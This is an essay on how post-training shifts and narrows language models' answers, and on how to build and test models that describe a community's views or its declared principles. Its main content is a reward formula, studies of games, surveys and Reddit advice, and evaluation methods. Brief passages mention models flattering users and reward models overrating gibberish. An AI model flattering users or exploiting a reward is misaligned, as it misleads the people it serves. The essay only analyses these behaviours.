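Asking everyone for permission would change who is in the data. If 90% of X's 700 supporters agreed to take part and only half of Y's 300 did, perhaps because Y was controversial, the data would cover 630 supporters of X and 150 of Y. Y's share of members would appear to be 19% instead of 30%. The builder could correct the totals with an anonymous survey, but the 150 might still be bolder or milder than Y's other supporters. The builder should still ask permission, but should also report the refusal rate.

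A model of declared principles avoids most of this, because it can be built from a few official texts whose publishers are easy to contact, without anyone's private conversations. But its builder needs permission for the model to interpret those texts as well as quote them. The people who wrote a principle may be happy to have it quoted and still object to a model being used to decide, in the movement's name, what it implies about somebody's dying father.

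## How training for approval shifts a model towards an ideal

Post-training can make a model's answers differ from the members', even if the builder chose the right texts, weighted them by author and got everyone's permission. Most users want a model that answers questions, so the builder will probably start from a model that already has post-training, or add some later. Members give some answers that outsiders would not approve of, and post-training makes those answers rarer.

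### The reward formula

Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on a second program, the reward model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers train the language model to score highly with it. If only the score mattered, the model would end up giving the top-scoring answer every time, even if that answer was gibberish that the reward model happened to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

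average r(x) − β × average log[π(x)/π0(x)]

Here x is an answer, r(x) is its reward, π0(x) is its probability under the base model, and π(x) is its probability after training. A larger β means a larger penalty for departing from the base model.

To find where this training ends, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. The move gains the difference between the two rewards, but the penalty grows as the second answer rises further above its base share. No move is worth making once r(x) − β log[π(x)/π0(x)] is the same for every answer. Rearranging this condition gives a formula that Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, use to explain their results:

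π*(x) ∝ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the final shares, multiply each answer's base probability by exp(r(x)/β), then divide by the total.

Suppose a base model fine-tuned on members' writings gives three answers to the donor who asks about their father's hospice, in the same proportions as the members. Outside raters find the first answer cold and the third one kind. (All the figures are invented.)

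| Answer | Base share | Reward | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, the money would do more good elsewhere | 50% | 0 | 20% | 4% |
| Give a little, and the rest where it does most good | 35% | 1 | 37% | 23% |
| Of course, it's a lovely way to remember him | 15% | 2 | 43% | 73% |

For β = 1, the three products are 0.50 × 1 = 0.50, 0.35 × 2.72 = 0.95 and 0.15 × 7.39 = 1.11, which add up to 2.56. The answer that only 15% of members would give now has a probability of 1.11 / 2.56 = 43%, the highest of the three. Halving β makes it dominant, because each extra point of reward then multiplies an answer's relative odds by 7.4 instead of 2.7.

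The formula can't give any probability to an answer that the base model would never produce. Reward training changes the proportions of views that are already there. Each reply is still something a member could have written, so a user who sees only a few may not notice anything wrong.

Even if the raters were a perfectly representative panel of members, training would make the model a worse description of the spread of views, although it would at least exaggerate the members' own majority. Suppose that each member approves only of their own answer, and that an answer's reward is four times the fraction of members who approve of it. The rewards are then 2, 1.4 and 0.6, and at β = 1 the shares become 69%, 26% and 5%. The majority view grows from half to more than two-thirds because its popularity counts once in the base model and again in the reward.

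### Narrowing before any reward

The formula covers only reward training, and a model's answers can become less varied before that begins. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested OLMo-2, whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. The researchers asked each copy to choose among options in stated proportions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and repeated the request 200 times. They measured the gap between the requested and actual proportions from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

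| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24 |
| After imitating example answers | 0.32 |
| After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 0.41 |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 0.44 |

The gap grew by about as much when the model learned to imitate example answers as when it learned people's preferences. In another model, Mistral-7B, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.45, although its developers describe post-training that involved only imitation. Further training doesn't seem to widen the gap by itself. Qwen2.5-Coder, a base model trained further on trillions of words and symbols of ordinary text and code, had a gap of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the original base model and 0.54 for the version trained to follow instructions. This is encouraging for anyone who fine-tunes a base model only on forum posts.

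These tests concern narrowing, which differs from a shift towards an ideal. A model that narrowed without shifting would repeat whatever most members think. To detect a shift, researchers need to compare models' output with what people actually say or do, including things that raters might not approve of.

### Predicting people in games

Shapira and colleagues made such a comparison using 120 pairs of models from 23 families. Each pair consisted of a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. The researchers tested how well each model predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games.

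In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum that lost value every round. In the persuasion game, a seller described a product of unknown quality and the buyer decided whether to trust the description, 20 times. In the negotiation game, the players negotiated the price of a single item. The rest of the decisions came from ten-round versions of two classic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

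For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history of the game so far, and read the probabilities it assigned to next words such as "accept" and "reject". They then calculated how strongly these probabilities correlated with people's choices, and tallied which model in each pair had the higher correlation.

| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
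| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot two-choice games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted people's choices better than post-trained models in 213 of the 235 comparisons involving repeated games. Post-trained models were better for games that people played only once, across all 12 types of game in the data, and for lotteries, where someone chooses between two gambles and has no opponent.

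The same reversal occurred within the repeated games. In the first round of bargaining, before the players had any history, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32. From the second round onwards they lost 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training helps models predict behaviour that follows simple norms, but makes it harder for them to predict people who bluff, retaliate or return a favour. Post-trained models also won on one-shot games and lotteries, so post-training did not just make them worse at everything.

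The researchers also ruled out several more mundane explanations. The result did not depend on text layout, which normally differs between base models, which see plain text, and post-trained models, which see text laid out as a chat. Base models won about five comparisons to one when both models saw plain text, and about as often when both saw the chat layout. Across ten wordings of the prompt, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons, including 105 to 3 with a wording that told the model to predict what a human would do. Their advantage was also greater among larger models.

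Counting wins makes the result look more uniform than it is. In the repeated two-choice games, the typical difference in correlation was only 0.04 for the smallest models and 0.11 for the largest, whereas in negotiation it was 0.35 to 0.43. The researchers excluded just over half the possible comparisons because the pairs rarely gave a valid answer or predicted people badly, though base models still won a majority under every other threshold they tried. Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons, and models from one family probably share many strengths and weaknesses, so these are not 235 independent pieces of evidence. The people in the repeated games were playing against language models, although nobody had told them so for certain. All the pairs were models whose weights anyone can download, and the largest commercial models might behave differently.

 

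The paper uses "normative" for two ideals. One is behaviour that raters approve of, such as being fair and cooperative. The other is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. For one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to this equilibrium than base models' predictions (an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28), and so were many people's choices. But in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few raters would call fair. Shapira and colleagues mention that one-shot games are common in textbooks, so post-training may have moved the models towards textbook answers as well as approved ones.

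### From games to opinions

Games record what people do when money or points depend on it, which is different from stating an opinion. A community member's view of shrimp welfare has no game-theoretic equilibrium, and a questionnaire gives the member no opponent to retaliate against. The closest parallel is probably a long forum thread, where people respond in kind to earlier slights and kindnesses. A post-trained model might write such replies too politely, but this is a guess from the results on games.

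According to Shapira and colleagues, Joseph Suh and colleagues found in 2025 that post-trained models were dramatically worse than base models at predicting opinions when they had no examples to work from. The games might suggest the opposite, because answering a survey is more like a one-shot decision. The difference between one-shot and repeated decisions doesn't carry over neatly to opinions. One possible reason is that theory predicts people's behaviour in simple games fairly well, but no theory of what people ought to think predicts their survey answers.

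### Samples between the average and the ideal

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, an earlier version of *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, put a number on the drift from average to ideal. If a model gives A as the average of some quantity, I as its ideal value and S as a sample (a single example, requested with no mention of either), the drift is

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

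The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive when the sample lies on the ideal's side of the average. Dividing α by the distance between the average and the ideal gives a score of 0 for a sample at the average and 1 for one at the ideal.

For daily hours of television, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25. The sample drifted 0.11 hours from the average, or 7% of the way to the ideal. People who answered similar questions in an earlier study gave 3.38, 1.63 and 2.87, a drift of 29%. When the researchers set GPT-4's temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most probable word, its average and sample were both 3.5, with no drift.

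The rest of the temperature-zero results look like artefacts of the prompt. All 40 samples lie between 2 and 4, whatever the question. They include 4 calories a day, against a stated average of 2,500, and 3 minutes a day on social media, against 144. They still count as drift towards the ideal whenever the ideal is below the average, which was usually the case.

A larger test used 500 quantities from ten areas of life. The researchers could score 444 of them, and GPT-4's samples fell on the same side of the average as the ideal for 304 of those, or 68%, where chance would give 50%. This is better evidence, although similar artefacts could have inflated the percentage.

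The most convincing experiment used an invented hobby called "glubbing", so GPT-4 could have no earlier information about it. The prompt listed how many hours 100 people spent glubbing, with an average of about 45, and gave each person a grade. When more glubbing earned better grades, GPT-4's samples averaged 46.7 hours. When less glubbing earned better grades, they averaged 36.5. When a middling amount earned the best grades, they averaged 45. GPT-4 reported the average correctly every time, so it hadn't misread the numbers. Telling it not to choose unusually low numbers didn't remove the downward shift.

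Sivaprasad and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions, measuring the percentage of samples on the ideal's side of the average.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 54% | 61% |
| Llama-2-13b | 61% | 64% |
| Llama-2-70b | 62% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8b | 61% | 72% |
| Llama-3-70b | 73% | 78% |

Post-training increased the drift towards the ideal in all five cases, but most of the base models already drifted. This could be because the people who wrote the training text drift too, as people did when asked about television. So a builder who avoids post-training still can't assume that the model will describe members without flattering them.

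### Advice on leaving a partner

Members of the subreddit r/relationship_advice often tell people to leave their partners, and they vote for comments that do so bluntly. This distinctive style of advice makes the subreddit a useful test of how post-trained models compare with a particular community. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared a highly rated comment on each of 11,565 posts with advice from four commercial or openly available models. A "leave ratio", calculated from words about leaving and staying, was 0.58 for the comments and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models.

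The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as members did, but were much less likely to tell anyone to act. When a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the shop, the top comment called this controlling behaviour and told her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano suggested a conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. Across all the posts, members used about five phrases that encouraged action for every one that offered sympathy or affirmation, while the models used about four phrases of sympathy or affirmation for every one that encouraged action.

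Uncertainty about the facts doesn't seem to explain this. On 891 posts, all four models independently classified the problem as harmful, but their leave ratio was still 0.39, compared with 0.64 for members.

van Nuenen argues that the gap is widest where members agree most. On 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments favoured leaving, the top comments had a leave ratio of 0.87 and the models ranged from 0.34 to 0.57. But choosing posts for their leave-oriented comments was bound to raise the members' figure. The models' ratios rose too, by 0.14 to 0.20, and their average was about half the members' figure both on these posts and overall. So the models did respond to clearer cases, from a much lower starting point.

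The study doesn't include base models, and van Nuenen names safety training as only one plausible cause, along with the averaging of many sources and the general design of assistants. The models received only the text of each post and weren't asked to answer as a member, so the main comparison shows what they advise by default. A separate test, which prompted them to imitate members, is more relevant to whether they can describe the community.

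### Whose ideal

The models' advice is not necessarily worse than the subreddit's, since a stranger who has heard one side of a quarrel may be right to suggest a conversation first. But that caution comes from the developer and the raters, and members of r/relationship_advice never adopted it as their ideal. Someone who used one of these models to represent the community would present a company's view of good advice as the members' own.

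A model's ideal can also differ from what people in general consider ideal. People in the earlier study said, on average, that about 14% of high-school students should ideally drink under age, while GPT-4 answered zero. GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal for 19 of the everyday quantities, and people did so for only one.

This matters just as much to someone who wants a normative model. In the hospice example, approval training moved the model away from both the members' most common answer and impartiality, towards the answer that outside raters found kind. It could likewise move a model of Catholic teaching towards tolerant answers on contraception if its raters preferred them. The model would then represent neither the Church's declared principles nor, except by accident, the opinions of Catholics.

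Reward training can help build a normative model if the reward reflects the builder's standard, for instance because raters follow detailed written guidelines. In that case, it is mostly useful that training narrows the model's range of answers, because a model of declared principles should give the same answer every time the principles settle a question. But if the principles leave a question open, such as whether women can be deacons, a model that always gives the higher-scoring answer will wrongly make it look settled.

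### Remedies for narrowed and shifted answers

Raising the temperature, the setting that gives less probable words a better chance, is the easiest remedy to try, but it doesn't work when the model overwhelmingly favours one answer. In some of the tests in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o's first choice was more than a million times as probable as its second. Restoring a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting is 2.

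Changing the instructions helps only a little if the model still has to give one answer at a time. The researchers tried seven variations, including warnings about bias and step-by-step procedures for choosing at random, and the best one reduced the average gap from 0.52 to 0.43. The procedures fail because they need a random number, and GPT-4o doesn't choose numbers randomly. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts.

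The model does much better when it states the proportions, as a report of members' views would. The gap was 0.03 in these tests, where the prompt contained the right proportions. On 100 questions from American surveys, it was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when the model answered as one simulated person after another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues developed a similar method, Verbalized Sampling, in which the model lists several responses with a probability for each. The two methods performed about equally well on the survey questions.

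Some uses, such as a simulated discussion among members, need separate answers. For these, the same researchers varied the order of the options and the wording of the question between requests, which reduced the error by 21%. That would still leave a gap of about 0.36, and shuffling the options may also add variety unrelated to what people think. A builder with survey data could instead use a random-number generator to pick a real respondent's set of answers, then ask the model to write as that person. This would correct the proportions and keep each person's views together, but the model might still soften what it wrote.

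The test with a prompt to imitate members suggests that it would. Van Nuenen told the models to respond to 500 posts as a commenter on r/relationship_advice would. This closed 48% of the gap in hedging and 38% of the gap in advice to leave, but the gap in giving permission to act grew by 77%. The models matched the forum's tone more easily than its willingness to give permission. The results also varied by model, with DeepSeek coming close to a typical comment while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging.

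Shapira and colleagues recommend using base models to predict behaviour over repeated interactions, but base models are awkward to question. When the researchers replaced a strictly formatted prompt with a looser one, the probability that base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to less than 10%. A builder might compromise by applying only part of the post-training. In an experiment on Qwen2.5, researchers added different fractions of the weight changes from post-training to the base model. The gap between requested and actual proportions was 0.20 with none of the changes, 0.46 with all of them and 0.52 with 125% of them. The researchers were looking for the cause of the narrowing, so a builder would still have to check whether a partly trained model follows instructions well enough to be useful.

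The remaining option is to train for the spread of answers directly. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned models on survey data to predict how opinions are distributed. This suits a descriptive model well but requires surveys of the community. Others have proposed changing the reward objective. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues (2025), cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that the standard method favours dominant preferences and that preserving the full range would require a term that rewards variety. The formula shows why this could work. If training started from an even spread of answers instead of the base model's, with β = 1 and each answer's reward equal to the logarithm of the share of members who hold that view, exp(r(x)) would equal that share. The model would then reproduce the members' proportions exactly, but the builder would have to know them first.

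## Testing a descriptive model and a normative one

A builder who trains a model on members' survey answers has to keep some answers back for testing. Otherwise the model can pass by repeating its training data, and the test won't show whether it can report members' opinions on new questions. Testing a descriptive model this way mostly takes care and money, because the builder can ask members what they think. A normative model is harder to test, because the right answers may be ones that no member has given.

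### Held-out surveys

A descriptive model can be tested against a held-out survey, which is one that the builder didn't use in training. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one model on tweets by committed Democrats and another on tweets by committed Republicans. They then prompted both models for opinions about public figures and groups, and compared the output with a 2020 survey by the American National Election Studies. The models matched the survey much better than several simpler methods did.

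This is a fairly demanding test, because the tweets and the survey answers came from different sources and people produced them for different reasons. But a bad result would have been hard to interpret, because the model might have failed to capture the views in the tweets, or people who tweet about politics might not think like people who answer surveys. A builder can distinguish these explanations by also surveying some of the people who wrote the training text.

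It is hard to keep the test answers out of the training text. The 2024 survey of effective altruists has been public since 2025, so recent forum posts used for training may include its averages. The builder could try to remove every post that discusses the survey, but would probably miss some. It seems safer to write new questions, preferably about something that happened after the training text ends, and put them to members and the model in the same week.

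### Measuring the distance

The next step is to compare two sets of percentages. Distributional fidelity means how closely the spread of a model's answers matches the spread in the target population, and a simple measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance. For each possible answer, take the difference between the share of members who give it (p) and the share of the model's answers that give it (q), ignoring the sign. Then add up the differences and halve the total:

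distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Suppose 40% of members would approve of the donor's gift to the hospice, 45% would not, and 15% are unsure, while the model gives those answers 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. The distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.10) = 0.10, so one in ten of the model's answers would have to change to match the members. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the model gives only answers that no member gives.

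Even a perfect model would show some distance by chance. With 100 answers to this question, it would be about 0.05 away from the true percentages on average, and with 1,000 answers, a little under 0.02. The survey has sampling error too, so a builder who reports a distance should also report the number of answers from both the model and the survey.

The measure ignores how far apart the answers are. If every member calls climate change a top priority, a model that always outputs "near-top priority" and one that always outputs "no resources at all" both get a distance of 1. For ratings, a builder should use a measure that also counts how many steps each answer has to move, such as the earth mover's distance.

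A model can also match every question separately and still fail badly on combinations of answers. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, a model that answers the three questions independently has a distance of 0 on each question, but a distance of 0.56 if the builder treats each full set of three answers as one option.

### Differences between groups

A model that is accurate about the community as a whole may still understate the differences between its members. In the 2024 survey, highly engaged effective altruists gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and less engaged ones gave 29.7%. If a model put these figures at 37% and 33%, its overall average would be about right, but the gap between the groups would be 4 points instead of 9.2.

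Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, found errors of almost exactly this size. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were. Each scenario placed one of 15 behaviours, such as kissing, talking or reading a newspaper, in one of 10 situations. They asked four models to estimate the average rating of each scenario in each society. For each scenario, they then divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey ratings. The average ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49 for all four models, so their estimates varied between societies less than half as much, on average, as the survey ratings did.

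Within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so they weren't just avoiding extreme numbers. They also often got the pattern of differences between societies wrong. For each scenario, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's estimates and the survey averages across societies. It averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that this may be because people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour.

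Asking questions in the local language helped a little, reducing the shortfall in variation by 22% to 69%, depending on the model, in a test on 16 societies. But no model, in either English or Arabic, reproduced the differences between people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, who had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second.

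The human ratings are imperfect, since about 70% of the people surveyed were students and the samples weren't representative. However, when GPT-5 was asked specifically about students, its correlation with the students' ratings was still only 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general question. The study also tested only models given a society's name, not models fine-tuned on its members' writing, which might do better. On the other hand, models might do worse at describing less engaged effective altruists, because the internet contains far less text about them than about Algeria.

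A builder needs both the ratio and the correlation. Training examples chosen to emphasise contrasts, as in He and colleagues' work on Reddit communities, could push the ratio up to 1 or beyond while exaggerating the wrong differences. A small overall error doesn't guarantee that the groups are right either. Before simulating any discussion, Jang and colleagues asked their 640 Korean agents eight policy questions from national surveys. The closest match was on whether to tackle environmental problems with stronger penalties or with voluntary efforts, where agents chose penalties 43% of the time and people 54%. But the agents' answers put pairs of demographic groups in the right order in only 10 of 22 comparisons. Among those aged 60 and over, 32% of agents chose penalties, compared with 53% of people.

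Tests should check variation within groups separately. On the original questionnaires, people picked a first and second choice from a longer list. Two people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair only 4–8% of the time, whereas two agents with the same characteristics did so 46–47% of the time.

### Passing for a member

Surveys test a model's opinions only on questions the builder thought of. Members of the community can test much more in conversation, including which arguments the model tends to use and which unstated assumptions it makes. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2011) proposed a test of this kind for people and called it the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for human. Paul Krugman had claimed that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. Caplan,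 a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians.

To test a model of effective altruists, a builder could put it in a chat room with five members of the movement, then have other members question all six and guess which one is the model. Random guesses would be right one time in six, so the model passes if the members' guesses are no more accurate than that.

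The judges have to know the community well. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and put ten philosophical questions to both the model and Dennett. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set of five, four of them by the model, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People with no background in philosophy did little better than that. If they had been the only judges, the model would have seemed a nearly perfect imitation. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work found the real answer 51% of the time, so they could tell the difference, though not reliably. A current model would probably do better than GPT-3, which is now very old.

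Judges also mustn't know who wrote what. Ilya Somin, another libertarian, tried writing as a liberal, and more readers thought he failed than thought he succeeded. Part of the problem, Somin explained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), was that readers already knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard.

Judges may recognise a machine by its style, even if its views match the members'. To check for this, the builder can include some well-informed outsiders who also pretend to be members. If judges catch the model much more often than the outsiders, something other than its opinions may be giving it away. Caplan cautioned that comparisons should be between people in the same field. A model that writes like an academic will stand out among members who have never read an economics paper, however accurately it states their views.

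Passing still wouldn't show that the model represents the whole community. A model that always answered as the same convincing malaria campaigner could fool every judge while leaving out everyone who puts animals or AI first. Judges also compare the model with their own idea of a member, which may be a stereotype. If they mistake a real effective altruist for the model because she doubts the importance of the far future, the model can pass by being more typical than real members. A builder should therefore publish how often judges mistook real members for machines.

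The test is also unsuitable for most normative models. A model that corrects members' mistakes should be easy to tell apart from real members, and so should a model of Catholic teaching that never departs from the catechism.

### Reactions to events

People who use a model of a community often want to know how members will react to something new. *Handle with CARE* tested this with 207 Reddit communities and 2,166 news articles about the coronavirus that users had shared there in 2020. Two versions of Google's Gemini model wrote one comment on each shared article, and the researchers compared the comments' attitude and tone with those of 9,947 real reactions. (GPT-5 labelled the tones, and people who checked a sample accepted 96.6% of its labels.)

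Naming the community in the prompt improved the overall profiles. The models became better at reproducing which communities were generally more negative, and how much attitudes varied within each one. For individual articles, the percentage of comments with the right attitude (positive, negative or neutral) hardly changed:

| What the model knew | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The article only | 63% | 59% |
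| The article and the community's name | 62% | 63% |
| The same plus the community's description, with step-by-step reasoning | 60% | 62% |

A tone chosen at random would have the right attitude 40% of the time, while the tone of the article's most upvoted real comment had it 68% of the time. Even without the community's name, the models were much closer to the real comment than to the random tone, presumably because grim news gets grim reactions almost everywhere. Adding the name did improve the newer model on another measure, raising the correlation between its attitudes and the real ones across posts from 0.13 to 0.34. But that model had started unusually low, and the older model's correlation rose only from 0.27 to 0.31.

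A model's overall profile can improve while its individual predictions don't, as happened with sarcasm. About 22% of real reactions were sarcastic, compared with 35–37% of the models' comments when no community name was given. With the name, description and reasoning, the models' rate fell to about 22%, but they matched the exact tone of individual reactions no more often than before. This average combines gains in some communities with losses in others. With the older model, adding the name made the predicted tone more accurate in 79 communities and less accurate in 85.

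The test used up to five of the most upvoted direct replies to each post as the real reactions. It therefore measures how well a model matches what voters in the community approve of, and a model that expresses an unpopular minority's view will score lower. This is appropriate for predicting what a visitor will see at the top of the page, but a builder who wants to describe everyone who comments should draw replies at random. One simulated comment per post also can't show whether a model captures disagreement about a particular event.

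### Why a survey can't mark a normative model

A normative model is supposed to differ from the community's members wherever they depart from the standard. If it were tested against a survey of their present views, each of these differences would count as an error, even when the builder intended it. On contraception, for example, a faithful model of Catholic teaching would be about 0.85 away from Pew's survey of US Catholics, even though it had made no mistake.

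A large distance isn't evidence of success either, since a model that answers at random may also be far from the survey. An invented example shows how easily the distance could mislead a builder. A community is deciding what to do about shrimp welfare, and we know both what its members think now and what they would think after a deliberative poll.

| | Fund it now | Run a trial first | Don't fund it | Distance from present views | Distance from views after deliberation |
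|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members now | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 | 0.30 |
| Members after deliberation | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model A | 58% | 32% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Model B | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Model A is an excellent descriptive model. Model B is no closer to the views of the members who deliberated than a copy of the present survey would be. Its distance from those views is ½ × (0.25 + 0.30 + 0.05) = 0.30. It looks idealised because it has moved a long way from present views and favours a trial, as those members did. However, 40% of them preferred something other than a trial, and model B reduces that share to 10%. Training for approval tends to narrow the range of answers in this way, and here the narrowing cancels whatever the model gained by favouring the trial.

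A better model of reflective views might give 35%, 55% and 10%. It would be 0.25 from present views and 0.05 from the views after deliberation. The builder needs the second row of the table to see that this is an improvement on model B.

The result also depends on what the builder claims. If the test scored only whether a model picked the most popular option after deliberation, model B would get full marks and model A none. That test is reasonable if the builder claims that the model gives the majority's reflective view, but not if the claim is that it represents the members' disagreements. And if only 100 members had taken part in the deliberation, chance could easily reverse the order of two distances as close as 0.28 and 0.30.

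Model-builders in other fields can sometimes avoid the problem. Jang and colleagues note that researchers have models debate questions with checkable answers, where agreement among the models is evidence that they are right. The question of whether to fund shrimp welfare has no answer to look up, so a builder needs something else to check the model's answers against.

### A rubric from declared principles

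The most direct substitute is a marking scheme. Someone who knows the declared principles writes a set of cases and works out what the principles imply in each. Raters then mark the answers against these implications without knowing which model wrote them. This suits Catholic teaching well, because the texts are detailed and an official body can settle disputes about them.

A rubric based on official texts works less well for effective altruism, since two official statements of impartiality seem to imply different answers about the hospice. The rubric's author has to choose between them, and the model then gets marks for agreeing with that choice. To limit this, the rubric should quote the passage that supports each answer and include cases that the principles leave open. A model should lose marks for giving a firm answer in those cases, as it should for treating the ordination of women deacons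 as settled. Even a perfect score would only show that the model follows the texts, which members might reject after reflection.

### Expert judgement

Experts can judge cases that a rubric doesn't cover. A moral theologian could assess a model's advice on a new fertility treatment, and a charity evaluator could check whether a model weighed the evidence properly. If the standard is what is right, regardless of what the community thinks, the test may have to rely on somebody's judgement.

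The main weakness of expert marking is that the choice of experts can decide the result. A panel drawn from AI safety organisations and a panel of development economists would probably mark the same model differently. Publishing each expert's marks and affiliation at least lets readers see how much the panel's composition matters.

Experts also make mistakes about what other people think. When the experts on Dennett tried to pick out his real answer, they chose a machine's about half the time. It must be harder to recognise what thousands of members would say after a process that hasn't taken place. A builder should therefore ask experts about things they know, such as whether an argument is sound or a figure is current, rather than ask them to guess what members would think on reflection.

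### Endorsement after deliberation

If the standard is reflective views, the best evidence comes from members who have deliberated. *DeliberationBench* applies this idea to chatbots' influence on their users. 4,088 Americans each discussed topics covering 65 policy proposals with one of six models. The researchers then compared the changes in participants' opinions with the changes in earlier deliberative polls. On average, proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the conversations.

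The averages hid a difference in the spread of opinion. On the political questions, the standard deviation of answers on a 0-to-10 scale fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by 0.11 after the conversations, although the rise wasn't significantly larger than in a control group who chatted about travel. The researchers suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

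They also give several reasons why the polls are an imperfect answer key. Experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing. Results go out of date, and the researchers left out questions on immigration because the relevant information had changed within a few years. A model might also influence people for the better in a way that a poll wouldn't, for instance by telling them something the briefing omitted, and it would then score lower even though it was right. For these reasons, they advise against training models to score well on the benchmark.

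One way a builder can use polls is to let members deliberate and then ask whether they endorse the model's answers. A model could do well on this test through flattery. Suppose the model's answer is that effective altruists, after careful thought, would find that they had been right about nearly everything and that their critics had misunderstood them. Many would endorse this, and a weekend with like-minded people might make them more willing to do so. To check for this, the builder could mix in answers written purely to please the group. If members endorse those just as often, their endorsement is evidence only that the model's answers please them.

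A better test is for the builder to publish the model's predictions before the event and for members to answer the questions without seeing them. The result doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the predictions, and the total variation distance between the predicted and actual answers measures their error.

If the builder has answers from before and after a poll, they can also test whether the model changes its mind as members do. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, did this using America in One Room. They had models answer as its 526 participants, read balanced briefings, and answer again. Five questions asked how far people agreed with statements about supporters of the other party, most of them hostile, such as that they don't know enough. Average scores changed as follows on a scale from 0 to 10:

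| | Change after the briefing |
|---|---|
| People | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

The human participants became slightly less hostile. GPT-5.1's simulated participants became more hostile, three models shifted five to seven times too far, and DeepSeek hardly shifted. Wali and Tayyab think the models reproduce a stereotype of the person they are imitating instead of reasoning from the briefing. They recommend running a small deliberative poll with real people before relying on any such simulation, rejecting models that shift in the wrong direction, and scaling down the results of those that shift too far.

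Their control experiment makes the sizes of these changes hard to interpret. When they replaced the political briefings with articles about pasta, gardening and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both moved by −0.75, more than three times as far as people moved after the real event. So some of the change after the political briefings may have nothing to do with the information in them. Subtracting the −0.75 leaves Gemini's response to the politics at −0.61, about three times the human figure instead of six and a half. The people also deliberated for a weekend, while the models only read. Scaling Gemini's changes wouldn't be enough anyway, because it moved in the opposite direction when the statements named the person's own party.

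Matching members' present views is a different test from changing in response to new arguments as members would. A model could copy the present survey perfectly and still respond to new arguments in a way that no member would. Wali and Tayyab sometimes suggest that the experiment shows that a good match with present views guarantees nothing about change, but it doesn't show this because the models didn't match present views very well. On one statement, GPT-5.1 started at 4.47 and people at 7.67.

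### Consistency checks

The easiest substitute doesn't require any people. The builder asks the model the same question in different words, reverses the order of the options, and checks whether its answers contradict each other, as the majority views of Ana, Ben and Chloe did. A model meant to give one considered view should pass this test, and a model meant to represent many members should pass it for each member it simulates.

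A model can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a model that rejects every proposal to spend money is consistent, even when the spending is justified. Rewarding consistency too heavily may also teach a model to give vague answers, because they rarely conflict with each other.

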